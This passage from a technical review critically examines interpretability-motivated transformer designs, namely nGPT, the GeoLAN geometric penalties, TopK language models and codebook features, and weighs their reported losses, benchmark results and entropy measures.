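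nGPT performs about as well without a separate step size for each coordinate. When Loshchilov and colleagues gave each block a single step size for all coordinates, the loss rose by 0.22 percent, and average accuracy on five tasks rose from 54.4 to 54.9 percent. Without the separate step sizes, nothing in the architecture distinguishes one axis of the residual stream from another, although the Adam optimizer still does during training, as it does in ordinary transformers.

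A coordinate's step size could still indicate what kind of information it holds. Coordinates with small steps change slowly from layer to layer and might hold information the model needs throughout, such as the language of a text, while those with large steps might hold intermediate results. The published histograms show only how the step sizes are distributed, but anyone with a trained nGPT could check what the slow and fast coordinates represent.

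The sphere doesn't rule out outlier coordinates either. In a unit vector with 1,024 entries, a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.03, but a single entry can be as large as 1, or 32 times that, which leaves room for the outliers that Dettmers found in ordinary transformers.

*Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* gives some evidence on how nGPT uses its coordinates. In the 3.6-billion-parameter pair, with a 4,096-dimensional stream, rounding to 4 bits damaged individual weights and activations equally in both models. The models differed when the 4,096 products in each dot product were added up. In nGPT the products were slightly correlated, by 0.0013 on average, compared with 0.00009 in the ordinary model. For D products with correlation ρ, the strength of the sum relative to the rounding noise is proportional to 1 + (D − 1)ρ. That comes to 6.4 for nGPT and 1.4 for the ordinary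 model, a ratio of 4.6, which is close to the measured difference.

The study suggests that an ordinary model can produce a large dot product from a few very large coordinates, whereas nGPT has to build it from many small contributions. The evidence is incomplete because individual values had similar distributions in the two models, and the study leaves the origin of the correlation open. If this explanation is right, nGPT is harder to interpret by reading single coordinates, because a dot product that depends on thousands of them can't be explained by just a few. The direction as a whole may still represent something simple.

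These studies measured losses, task scores and numerical properties of the weights and activations, but not readability, for example with AutoInterp scores or circuit sizes. The 1.2-billion-parameter pair would be unusually well suited to a comparison of readability, because the two models are matched in size and very nearly in loss.

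## A penalty instead of a hard limit: GeoLAN

nGPT fixes the length of every vector but lets the vectors crowd together on one part of the sphere. Pan and Woodard (2026), in *GeoLAN*, tried to reduce such crowding with soft constraints, penalties that they added to the training loss of existing models. Unlike the nGPT teams, they set out to make models easier to interpret.

### The narrow cone

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that token vectors lie in a narrow cone in almost every layer of the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Researchers call this crowding anisotropy, and an even spread over all directions isotropy. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found the same crowding in transformers for images and audio, so the statistics of language can't fully explain it. The study links the crowding to attention, where it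 appears as training pushes for sharp attention patterns.

The cone may be partly an illusion. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes evidence that the vectors of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa drift in a shared direction and look like a cone only in low-dimensional plots.

This affects how we should measure crowding. The vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) all lie within 12 degrees of each other, so they look crowded if we compare angles. But they vary equally along both axes around their average, (10, 0). Pan and Woodard use IsoScore, which ranges from 0 to 1 and would give these vectors a perfect 1 because it ignores the average, as *IsoScore* (2021) explains. They also report "cone concentration", the share of variance in the ten directions with the most variance. Variance is measured around the average too, so neither measure can detect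 a shared drift.

### Two penalties

The isotropy penalty starts by rescaling the token vectors to length 1. It then picks a random direction u, takes the dot product of every vector with u, and computes the variance of the results. The squared entries of a unit vector sum to 1, so if the vectors spread evenly over d dimensions, the variance along each direction is 1/d. The penalty is the average squared deviation from this value:

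L_iso = average over u of (Var(z · u) − 1/d)²

Pan and Woodard estimate the penalty with 64 random directions per batch. In two dimensions, for example, the target variance is 0.5. If half the vectors are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), the variance is 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second, and the penalty is 1/8.

The attention penalty acts on each head's attention matrix, which has one row per token showing how much that token attends to each of the others. If every token attends only to the first one, all rows are identical and the matrix has rank 1. The penalty measures this with singular values, which show how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. Dividing them by their sum gives shares sⱼ, whose entropy is H = −Σⱼ sⱼ ln sⱼ. The entropy is 0 for a matrix of rank 1 and highest when all singular values are equal. The penalty adds up the squared shortfalls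 over all heads:

L_attn = Σ over heads of (ln d_k − H)²

Here d_k is the number of dimensions each head works with. A head can have high entropy without gathering information widely. For example, if every token attends only to itself, the singular values are all equal, so the entropy is high.

Training minimizes the usual loss plus 0.001 times the isotropy penalty and 0.01 times the attention penalty, both summed over layers. The two weights rise from zero over the first 500 steps. Pan and Woodard say this is because strong geometric pressure at the start can prevent a model from learning basic token statistics. That reason applies mainly to training from scratch. Their models had already learned those statistics, so the gradual increase probably served to avoid a sudden disturbance.

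The published weights make the attention penalty far larger than the isotropy penalty. The isotropy penalty can't exceed about 2/d², which is about 0.0000001 for Llama-3-8B, where d is 4,096. Weighted and summed over layers, it adds at most a few billionths to a loss of around 2. The attention penalty adds about 10 if each of the model's 1,024 attention heads falls short of its target entropy by 1. Unless the code scales the terms differently from the formulas, the isotropy penalty could hardly have influenced training. Pan and Woodard didn't test the penalties separately, so any effects they found may come from the attention penalty alone.

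### Results by model size

They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3-8B on 10 billion tokens of web text. Each model had three versions, each run with four random seeds: a plain baseline, a control with weight decay, and GeoLAN without weight decay. The table compares GeoLAN with the control. The p-values estimate how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the two methods had the same effect.

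| Model | Variance in top 10 directions, final layer (control → GeoLAN) | p | MMLU accuracy (control → GeoLAN) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 84.53% → 85.34% | 0.23 | 24.55% → 25.10% | 0.40 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 88.72% → 88.19% | 0.32 | 59.20% → 59.95% | 0.17 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32.71% → 32.37% | 0.09 | 62.35% → 62.50% | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 97.79% → 97.55% | 0.13 | 72.90% → 72.10% | 0.07 |

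None of these differences is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Pan and Woodard emphasize effect sizes, which divide a difference by its variation between seeds. The effect at 8B is large (−1.33), but only because the seeds gave nearly identical results. The 8B model's IsoScore rose only from 0.0132 to 0.0134, and its top ten directions still hold 32 percent of the variance. Pan and Woodard say that GeoLAN turned the model's collapsed cone into a sphere, but on a sphere with 4,096 dimensions the top ten directions would hold about 0.2 percent.

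The GeoLAN paper does cite a p-value of 0.027 for the 8B model, from a comparison with the plain baseline. Averaged over all layers, the concentration was 0.6 percentage points lower with GeoLAN than with the baseline. It was 0.7 points lower than with the control, with a p-value of 0.22. The baseline is arguably the fairer comparison, since it differs from GeoLAN only in the penalties. But with four models, five geometric measures and two comparisons for each, about two of the 40 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance.

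GeoLAN matched or beat the control's MMLU accuracy in three of the four models, which Pan and Woodard take as evidence that it preserves capability. The 1B result doesn't support this, because that model scores about 25 percent, the same as guessing. The 4B and 8B results suggest that any loss of accuracy at those sizes is small.

At 12B, accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Pan and Woodard call this an "alignment cost" and suggest that clean geometry kept the model from using opaque shortcuts. But the geometry hardly changed at that size, so there is little sign that the model gained anything in exchange for the lost accuracy. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, the 12B GeoLAN model preferred stereotyped sentences 66.75 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for the baseline (p = 0.007). The control's rate was 67.2 percent, and its difference from GeoLAN could easily be chance (p = 0.24).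 The penalties also slowed training by 15 to 20 percent.

### Whether small models need to stay crowded

Pan and Woodard conclude that there is a "scale floor". They think small models depend on superposition to fit many concepts into few dimensions, so forcing their vectors apart harms these models, and that only larger models can spread their vectors evenly.

The evidence that GeoLAN harmed the 1B model is weak. Concentration rose in the final layer, but its average over all layers rose slightly less with GeoLAN than with the weight-decay control (0.47 points over the baseline, compared with 0.50). The penalties therefore did no more damage than an ordinary training setting. GeoLAN also slightly increased the number of questions the 1B model answered consistently when they were reworded, from 773.5 to 775.25 (p = 0.04).

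Even if the harm were real, failure at one model size wouldn't establish a threshold. The model with the clearest gains is also the only Llama, and it started with a third of its variance in the top ten directions, compared with 85 to 98 percent in the Gemmas. Its family, starting geometry or size could explain its better response. Testing several sizes of Llama would help separate these explanations.

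The proposed mechanism is doubtful too, because superposition doesn't require crowding. In the first example of superposition, three features share a plane, 120 degrees apart. If they are active one at a time and equally often, the vectors have a variance of 0.5 in every direction, so the isotropy penalty is zero even though the model is in full superposition. Superposition isn't limited to small models either. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) suggests that open models from 100 million to 70 billion parameters all use it heavily.

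The best evidence against the scale floor comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*. They found that small models are usually the most crowded in their family, and they wrote a penalty that pushes pairs of token vectors apart. They then continued training four small models with and without it and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks:

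| Model | Ordinary training | With the spreading penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.57 | 55.68 |

Training Qwen3-0.6B from scratch with the penalty raised its average score from 34.84 to 36.01, although several individual scores fell. Three of the four models are smaller than the Gemma model that supposedly fell below the minimum size. The results show that small models can benefit from spreading their vectors out, but they don't prove that GeoLAN could work at 1B, because it uses a different penalty.

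Large models don't always have well-spread embeddings either. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six modern models and found that GPT-OSS-120B's were about 60 times more anisotropic than the next worst.

### Even spreading and readability

If GeoLAN had worked perfectly, every direction would have the same variance, and rotating all the vectors would leave those variances unchanged. The penalty therefore couldn't distinguish a model whose coordinates each stand for a single concept from one whose concepts lie at arbitrary angles to the coordinates. IsoScore is designed to be unchanged by rotation. In the 8B model, the main directions of variance agreed slightly less between seeds under GeoLAN, and Pan and Woodard warn that interpretability researchers can't assume neurons will line up from one training run to the next.

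Uneven variance can even make activations easier to interpret. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) tracked isotropy across the layers of five models as they answered multiple-choice questions. Isotropy rose through the early layers, then dropped sharply. At the drop, the vectors separated into clusters, one for each answer. On one benchmark, answers read directly from Qwen3-8B's activations were 33 percent accurate at the layer before the drop and 96 percent accurate at the next layer. Artificially raising isotropy at that layer broke up the clusters and significantly reduced accuracy.

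This is unsurprising because the centres of four clusters differ along at most three directions, and separating the clusters widely concentrates variance in those directions. A penalty for uneven variance discourages the structure that lets someone read off the model's answer. It might still help in layers where the dominant directions carry no useful information, but GeoLAN applies the same target to every layer.

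Earlier attempts to change isotropy had mixed effects on performance. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that making vectors less evenly spread tended to improve fine-tuning across three models and nine tasks. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) cites an evaluation by Ding and others that found no significant gains from methods for correcting anisotropy.

Pan and Woodard's main evidence of readability is that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, needs fewer principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) to recover a concept. They report a marked reduction at 8B, but the published averages are 503.8 for the control and 504.2 for GeoLAN. GeoLAN needed slightly more components if these figures are counts, and improved by less than 0.1 percent if they are scores.

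A real reduction would still be weak evidence, because a concept could line up with high-variance directions that each carry several other concepts too. The researcher also has to choose the concept and label examples of it before training the probe, so a good probe doesn't show what an unfamiliar direction represents. Pan and Woodard did not report AutoInterp scores or circuit sizes.

### The stickiness theorem

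GeoLAN also includes a theoretical argument inspired by the Kakeya problem, which concerns how tightly thin tubes pointing in different directions can be packed. In this argument, each token's path through the layers is a tube, and a model is K-sticky if two limits on clustering hold with constant K. A lower K means less clustering, and 1 is the ideal. According to the theorem, the activation space of a sticky model divides into "grains". Each token stays in one grain, different grains are nearly at right angles, and a linear probe can read each grain with little interference from the others.

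The proof defines grains as the connected pieces of the region that the tubes fill, without linking them to concepts. Every model has such pieces, so the proof doesn't need stickiness to produce them. Thick enough tubes all merge into one grain, and thinning them enough can put any two paths that don't meet in separate grains.

Grains are separate regions, but separate regions aren't necessarily at right angles. The probe result requires right angles, so the proof assumes them, in the form of a limit of 1/K on the overlap between the grains' subspaces. At the ideal value of K = 1, the limit is 1, which any two subspaces satisfy. The limit becomes stricter as K grows, so the theorem guarantees the least interference for the models with the most clustering. The claim that small input changes have little effect on outputs also rests on an assumption, that each layer responds smoothly. The theorem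 therefore gives no reason to expect that a lower penalty will make a model more readable.

### Choosing a weight or choosing a limit

Anyone with the weights of an existing model can add a penalty to the loss and fine-tune, whereas an architecture like nGPT requires redesigning the residual stream and repeating the original training. Unlike a hard limit, a penalty can also be partly overridden during training if it suits the model badly.

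The disadvantage of a penalty is that the developer chooses how much the constraint matters, but not how closely the model will satisfy it. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) needed seven full training runs to find a penalty weight that set half of a network's weights to zero. For some problems, no penalty weight works. In one of their examples, which has a single variable, every penalty weight either leaves the limit violated or overshoots it and makes the main objective much worse. GeoLAN's penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.01 similarly don't determine how even the vectors will be, and Pan and Woodard used the same pair for models whose starting concentrations ranged from 33 to 98 percent.

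Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit directly and adjusting the penalty weight automatically during training. The weight rises while the model violates the limit and falls once the model is within it. For instance, a developer could require that the top ten directions hold at most 20 percent of the variance, then report whether the model complied and how much accuracy it lost. The researchers accept that ordinary penalties may suit preferences that aren't strict requirements. Spreading variance evenly is probably one of those preferences until someone shows that it makes models easier to interpret.

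A limit that holds on the training data can still fail on new text. An even spread has another weakness as a guarantee, because variance is a property of a set of vectors, so no single activation can satisfy or violate it. In nGPT, by contrast, anyone can check that a single token's vector has length 1.

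## A sparse residual stream: TopK language models

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) constrains transformers so that, after most layers, at most 64 of the hidden state's 1,024 or 2,048 entries can be nonzero. This gives a reader particular coordinates to examine, which nGPT and GeoLAN do not.

TopK language models are designed to avoid two weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, either the autoencoder failed to learn it or the language model never represented it, and researchers can't easily tell which. Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random seeds also learn different features. A TopK language model builds in TopK, the operation that makes many autoencoders sparse, so researchers don't have to train a second network to find the sparse vector.

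### How a layer becomes sparse

Let x be the vector that enters the operation and τₖ(x) its k-th largest entry. The output is

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) if xᵢ ≥ τₖ(x), and 0 otherwise

Here f is applied to each entry separately, and the paper's example is ReLU. With ReLU, every output lies in the sparse non-negative cone. If fewer than k entries are positive, fewer than k output entries are nonzero.

Suppose the vector has five entries and k is 2. The operation turns (1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 2.0, 0.9) into (1.2, 0, 0, 2.0, 0). If the next layer adds (0.1, 0, 0.2, −1.5, 0.8), the sum is (1.3, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8), which the operation turns into (1.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.8). The fourth entry is now zero, although it was still positive after the addition. The fifth would have been 1.7 if the operation hadn't removed its 0.9 earlier.

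Training methods for transformers suit dense activations, so the team phased the sparsity in, which they call annealing:

y = αf(x) + (1 − α)TopK(x)

The factor α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20 percent of training (4,000 of 20,000 steps). The top k entries keep their full value throughout, while the others shrink. At α = 0.5, the first vector in the example becomes (1.2, 0, 0.2, 2.0, 0.45). With ReLU, the stream has no negative entries even at α = 1, so annealing introduces sparsity gradually, but the ban on negative values applies from the start. Takahashi and colleagues say annealing greatly improves convergence, but they give no results for models trained without it.

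The last two layers are dense. In an 8-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity was 19.40 with every layer sparse, 17.06 with one dense layer at the end and 16.13 with two, compared with 14.67 for the ordinary model. The output layer must score 32,000 tokens from the final vector, and 64 non-negative numbers may be too few for that. The last two steps between the sparse code and the prediction are therefore as opaque as in any other transformer.

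### Before or after the addition

Whether the residual stream is sparse depends on where the model applies TopK. If it applies TopK to the feed-forward block's output before adding that output to the stream, each feed-forward block writes at most 64 entries, but the stream soon fills up. Twenty-two layers could together write to all 1,024 coordinates, and the attention blocks also add dense vectors. If the model applies TopK after the addition, the stream is sparse at the end of each layer.

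Takahashi and colleagues (2025) don't say whether TopK comes before or after the addition to the residual stream. Their diagram shows a feed-forward block, a TopK step and the residual stream, but doesn't make the order clear. They do say that TopK makes the model's hidden states equivalent to an autoencoder's features, which is only true if TopK comes after the addition. In a Japanese version, also called *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) say they apply TopK to the output of each layer, which also suggests it comes after the addition. The rest of the discussion assumes so.

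Even then, the stream is sparse only between layers. Within a layer, the attention block first adds its output to the stream, so the feed-forward block receives a dense sum.

### Loss and depth

The team trained ordinary and TopK versions of the Llama architecture with the same settings on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The last column gives the increase in loss in nats, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities.

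| Width | Layers | Dense perplexity | TopK perplexity | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

The penalty more than doubles between 8 and 24 layers at both widths. At width 2,048, the sixteen extra layers lower the dense model's loss by 0.18 nats and the TopK model's by only 0.06. At both widths, the 8-layer dense model has a lower loss than the 24-layer TopK model. Current language models are much deeper than 8 layers, so the penalty's growth with depth is a worse sign for the design than the size of any single penalty.

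The growing penalty was found on text similar to the training data, and it doesn't appear on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. On WikiText, the 8-layer TopK model of width 2,048 has a perplexity of 46.94, compared with 15.04 for the dense one. At 24 layers the figures are 21.98 and 11.73, so the gap is smaller but still large. The WikiText results are erratic, however. Making the last two layers dense lowered perplexity on held-out training text but raised it on WikiText from 44.93 to 71.23.

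### Task accuracy

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance" and describe the accuracy differences at width 2,048 and 24 layers as just a few points. Their own results for that pair contradict this:

| Test | Guessing | Dense | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 25% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 25% | 29.5% | 21.4% |
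| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 25% | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25% | 25.4% | 27.8% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 50% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | near 0% | 38.8% | 35.1% |

On ARC-Easy, the dense model scores 39 points above guessing and the TopK model 8 points above, so the TopK model loses about four fifths of the measurable ability. HellaSwag shows a similar proportional loss. The close results on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande are not very informative, because the dense model is barely better than guessing on both. LAMBADA is the one test where the dense model does well and the TopK model stays fairly close. At width 1,024 and 24 layers, the TopK model scores slightly higher, with 33.3 percent compared with 31.6 for the dense model.

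### Paying with width

The claim makes more sense when a TopK model is compared with a narrower dense one. A 24-layer TopK model of width 2,048 has a perplexity of 11.63, close to the 11.76 of a dense model half as wide. With 8 layers, widening the TopK model from 1,024 to 4,096 lowered its perplexity from 16.13 to 10.16. Widening it again to 8,192 didn't help, with a perplexity of 10.28.

The 2026 version explicitly makes this comparison, using TopK models of width 3,072 and dense models of width 1,024. Takahashi and colleagues say they added the extra width to give the constrained model the same expressive power. The perplexity column in this version appears to contain losses, since the dense entries are exactly the logarithms of the earlier perplexities.

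| Layers | Dense loss, width 1,024 | TopK loss, width 3,072 | Dense ARC-Easy | TopK ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.686 | 2.357 | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| 16 | 2.539 | 2.277 | 54.1% | 44.4% |
| 24 | 2.465 | 2.246 | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The wider TopK models now have lower loss at every depth, but their lead shrinks from 0.33 nats to 0.22 as layers are added. The extra width partly hides the depth penalty. The version has no dense model wider than 1,024, but the 2025 results include dense models of width 2,048. Compared with these, the TopK model of width 3,072 has lower loss with 8 layers (2.357 compared with 2.418) and slightly higher loss with 24 (2.246 compared with 2.233). The width needed to make up for the constraint therefore seems to increase with depth.

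A wider residual stream requires more memory and compute because every matrix that reads from or writes to it grows at least in proportion to its width. A model of width 3,072 therefore has at least three times as many weights as a model of width 1,024 with the same number of layers.

Average accuracy over the six tests is within two points of the dense model's, and Takahashi and colleagues again call the performance comparable. On ARC-Easy, however, the TopK models score about 10 points lower at every depth, even though they predict text better. This is a problem for loss-matched baselines, because two models with the same loss can differ in what they can do. The WikiText figures suggest that TopK models may do worse on text unlike their training data, though nobody has directly tested whether this explains the ARC-Easy gap. Science questions in a test format are unlike most web text.

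### Why depth might help so little

Neither version explains the depth penalty, so the reasons given here are hypotheses. The penalty may grow with depth partly because deeper models have more constrained layers. With two dense layers at the end, an 8-layer model has 6 sparse layers and a 24-layer model has 22. At width 2,048, the penalty per sparse layer falls from 0.016 nats at 8 layers to 0.010 at 24.

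The obvious suspect is the limit of 64, but the evidence points elsewhere, at least in shallow models. The team varied k in the 8-layer model of width 1,024:

| Entries kept (k) | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | Dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 18.75 | 17.32 | 16.55 | 16.13 | 15.91 | 15.89 | 15.81 | 14.67 |

The same experiments include accuracy figures, but several rows are exact copies of others, apparently by mistake. Allowing 512 entries instead of 64 removes only about a fifth of the loss penalty. If roughly half the entries of x are negative, ReLU alone would leave about 512, so TopK hardly does anything at that setting. The ban on negative values may therefore raise the loss more than the sparsity does. A coordinate needs both signs to represent two opposed properties. Training a model with ReLU on the stream and no TopK would test this explanation,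 as would training one that keeps the 64 entries largest in absolute value, with their signs.

Deletion may matter more as depth increases. In an ordinary stream, a weak signal that layer 3 writes is still there at layer 20 unless something cancels it. In a TopK stream, the signal has to rank among the top 64 entries after every layer in between. If an entry had a 95 percent chance of surviving each layer, it would survive 6 sparse layers 74 percent of the time and 22 layers 32 percent. Later layers can write the information again, but that leaves them less capacity for new information.

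The same problem affects gradients. No gradient flows back through an entry that TopK or ReLU has set to zero, so the residual connection carries gradients directly to the early layers only through coordinates that stay active at every layer.

A fixed k could also waste capacity, because some tokens need more features than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let the number of active features vary between tokens while fixing the average. Their autoencoders reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK autoencoders did. A language model might benefit too, but raising k to 512 had only a small effect, which suggests the gain would be modest at 8 layers.

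Finally, the training settings may suit dense models better. The published setup lists one learning rate for all models, and a deep TopK model might need a different one. Repeating the k experiment with 24 layers would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Two entropy measures

The papers call each coordinate of the stream a neuron. To measure how selective neurons are, Takahashi and colleagues first calculated token entropy. For each neuron, they computed its average activation on each token in the vocabulary, then divided each average by the sum of all the averages. Token entropy is the entropy of the resulting shares, calculated with the same formula that GeoLAN applies to singular values.

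A coordinate that responds equally to n tokens scores ln n, so scores range from 0 for a single token to 10.4 for all 32,000.

In the 24-layer dense models, token entropy starts at about 9.3 to 9.5, drops sharply between layers 5 and 7, then climbs back to 8 or 9. In the TopK models, it stays between 6 and 7 until the last two layers, where it jumps because those layers are dense. An entropy of 6 to 7 corresponds to an equal response to about 400 to 1,100 tokens, and an entropy of 9.4 corresponds to an equal response to about 12,000.

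The measured entropies show that the active coordinates depend strongly on the current token, since coordinates that switched on regardless of the token would have much higher entropy. But the lower figure doesn't mean that the tokens activating a coordinate have anything in common. If each token always activated its own 64 randomly chosen coordinates, each coordinate would respond to about 1,000 unrelated tokens at width 2,048, with an entropy of about 6.9, and to about 2,000 at width 1,024, with an entropy of 7.6. The measured values are only a little lower.

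Token entropy also misses features that depend on context. A coordinate that was active throughout every quotation would respond to thousands of tokens and look unselective, even though it could be described in a few words. The comparison with the dense models is also a problem, because the shares only make sense if the averages aren't negative. Ordinary stream coordinates take both signs, and the definition doesn't cover negative averages.

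The team's other measure, semantic entropy, is meant to measure whether a coordinate's tokens are related. For each coordinate, they selected the tokens with the highest average activations (above 70 percent of the 99.9th percentile). They calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair, giving more weight to common tokens, and sorted the similarities into 1,000 bins. Semantic entropy is the entropy of that histogram, in bits. It was about 4.3 to 4.4 in the dense models and 3.0 to 3.7 in the sparse layers of the TopK models, and it was lower in the wider model.

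This measures how alike the similarities are, regardless of how high they are. If a coordinate responds only to "the" and "turbine", the similarities fill at most two bins (each token with itself, and the two with each other), so the score can't exceed 1 bit. A coordinate for "three", "four" and "seventeen" can reach almost 2 bits if the three pairs differ in similarity. The unrelated pair would then be rated more coherent than the number words. Setting most activations to zero may well reduce how many tokens pass the threshold, which tends to lower the score.

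The paper doesn't point out that two of its models are closely matched on loss, which strengthens the entropy results. The 24-layer TopK model of width 2,048 has nearly the same perplexity as the dense model of width 1,024 but lower entropy on both measures, so a higher loss can't explain the difference. However, the TopK model scores 32.6 percent on ARC-Easy, compared with 56.3 percent for the dense model. In the 2026 version, the entropy figures still come from models of width 1,024 and 2,048, while the accuracy table uses width 3,072, so the entropy and accuracy results describe different models.

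### Steering with a single coordinate

To test whether single coordinates affect the output, the team picked some with low semantic entropy and labelled them by hand from the tokens that activated them most. They then added a constant between 5 and 30 to one coordinate at every position and let the model continue "Once upon a time,". Adding this much will usually push the coordinate into the top 64 and displace the weakest one there. This side effect is easier to trace than on a sphere, where a steering edit shrinks everything else in the stream.

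Without steering, the model began a story about two brothers. Raising a "science" coordinate in layer 17 produced a fluent passage about scientists and a young man from Kiev. Raising a "history" coordinate in layer 18 produced text about Romans and Greeks. When the "number" coordinate in layer 19 was raised, the text broke down into strings of number words.

In the main example, steering a "work" coordinate in layer 22 produced a passage about a huge power plant and a challenging project, which then became repetitive text about engines and what drove them. A reader who saw only that text might have labelled the coordinate "energy" or "machinery". The published evidence is one sampled text per concept, with no count of how often steering succeeded and no comparison with randomly chosen coordinates. It shows that a single coordinate can change the topic, but not that most coordinates have a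 reliable effect or that these labels are the right ones. All the steered coordinates are also in the last third of the network, where an edit can raise the probability of related words without much further processing.

### Following one coordinate through training

The design's clearest advantage over autoencoders is that researchers can look up the same coordinate, such as coordinate 894, at any layer or checkpoint. Features from autoencoders trained on different layers or checkpoints have no fixed correspondence, so researchers have to match them afterwards.

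Takahashi and colleagues tracked the "work" coordinate, number 894, through training. During the first 1,000 steps, it responded selectively to the token "work" only in the lower layers. Later in training, it did so in nearly all layers. At step 1,000 α was still 0.75, so the coordinate began to specialize while the model was far from sparse.

A coordinate with a constant number doesn't necessarily have a constant meaning. The residual connection carries each coordinate from one layer to the next, so if the embedding of "work" has a large entry at position 894, that entry can persist through the network as long as it stays in the top 64. The coordinate might then indicate only that the current token is "work", which a reader already knows from the text. It would be more interesting to find a coordinate that responds to the idea of work in sentences that don't use the word, but this test doesn't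 cover that case. The numbering is also arbitrary. As on the simplex, swapping two coordinates throughout the model doesn't change what it computes, so "work" could correspond to a different coordinate in a model trained from another seed.

### The missing autoencoder

Takahashi and colleagues claim that TopK models are about as interpretable as sparse autoencoders, but they didn't train an autoencoder for comparison. They compared TopK models with the individual coordinates of a dense stream, which researchers already expect to be hard to read. The relevant alternative is a dense model with an autoencoder added afterwards, since that keeps the dense model's accuracy.

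The autoencoder would also have an advantage because it can use many more features than the stream has dimensions, like the 16,384 that Levinson used for Gemma-2-9B. A TopK stream has exactly as many coordinates as dimensions, and adding more makes the whole model larger. With only 1,024 coordinates for everything it represents, the model is under pressure to encode concepts as combinations of coordinates. There are about 2³⁴⁰ ways to choose which 64 entries are active, far more than the 1,024 single coordinates, and nothing in the architecture prevents the model from learning to use those combinations.

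AutoInterp scores would help to show how far this happens. Korznikov and colleagues, who apply TopK inside the feed-forward blocks, used such scores to compare their neurons against a loss-matched dense model. A useful experiment would compare the scores of the TopK stream's coordinates with those of features from an autoencoder trained on the dense 24-layer model of width 1,024. That model has nearly the same loss as the TopK model and much better accuracy on ARC-Easy.

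## Activations built from a learned list of vectors: codebook features and Backpack models

A TopK model can gain readable units only by becoming wider. Two designs from 2023 avoid this limit by building activations from a learned list of vectors, which can have far more entries than the activations have dimensions. Codebook features do this inside a transformer's layers, and Backpack models do it for the final vector that determines the prediction.

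### Replacing an activation with codes

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) add codebooks to the blocks of an ordinary trained model. A codebook is a list of learned vectors called codes, usually 10,000 of them. When a block produces a vector a, the codebook replaces it with the sum of the k codes that have the highest cosine similarity to a.

Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 0), and k is 2. For a = (3, 1), the cosines are 0.95, 0.89, 0.32 and −0.95, so the output is (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). The vector (6, 2) points the same way and also gives (2, 1). Each code is either added unscaled or left out, so the codebook has finitely many possible outputs. In a TopK language model, by contrast, the active coordinates can take any positive value.

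Codes also avoid the rotation problem. If we rotated the activations and the codes together, the codebook would still select the same codes, so a reader can refer to code 2,543 whether or not the axes mean anything. With k = 1, the codes resemble the separate corners that Mehta wanted, except that the model learns their positions during training.

Each attention head has its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before it is added to the residual stream. In a feed-forward block, the codebook also acts on the output just before this addition. The stream is still an ordinary sum, and if only the attention heads have codebooks, the feed-forward blocks still add continuous vectors to it. *CodeUnlearn* (2024), which uses codes to make a model forget chosen information, instead places a single codebook after the addition. Allowing only one code there significantly hurt performance, so the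 method uses several.

### Training through a choice

A small change to the activation a usually leaves the selected codes, and therefore the output, unchanged. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and ordinary training can't send a useful gradient back through the codebook. Tamkin and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, which treats the codebook in the backward pass as if it had copied its input. Only the selected codes receive gradients.

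Training also penalizes the squared distance between the activation a and the sum of codes that replaces it. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this penalty the codes can keep growing and make training unstable. The penalty updates only the codes, because letting it change a as well damaged the model's abilities.

Retraining the model around its codebooks was essential. In a 24-layer model with codebooks on its attention heads, next-token accuracy was 46.2 percent when the team trained everything and 31.2 percent when they froze the original weights and trained only the codes. They didn't tune each variant thoroughly, but the gap is large. The codes therefore describe the retrained model, which may not work in the same way as the original.

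### A test with known states

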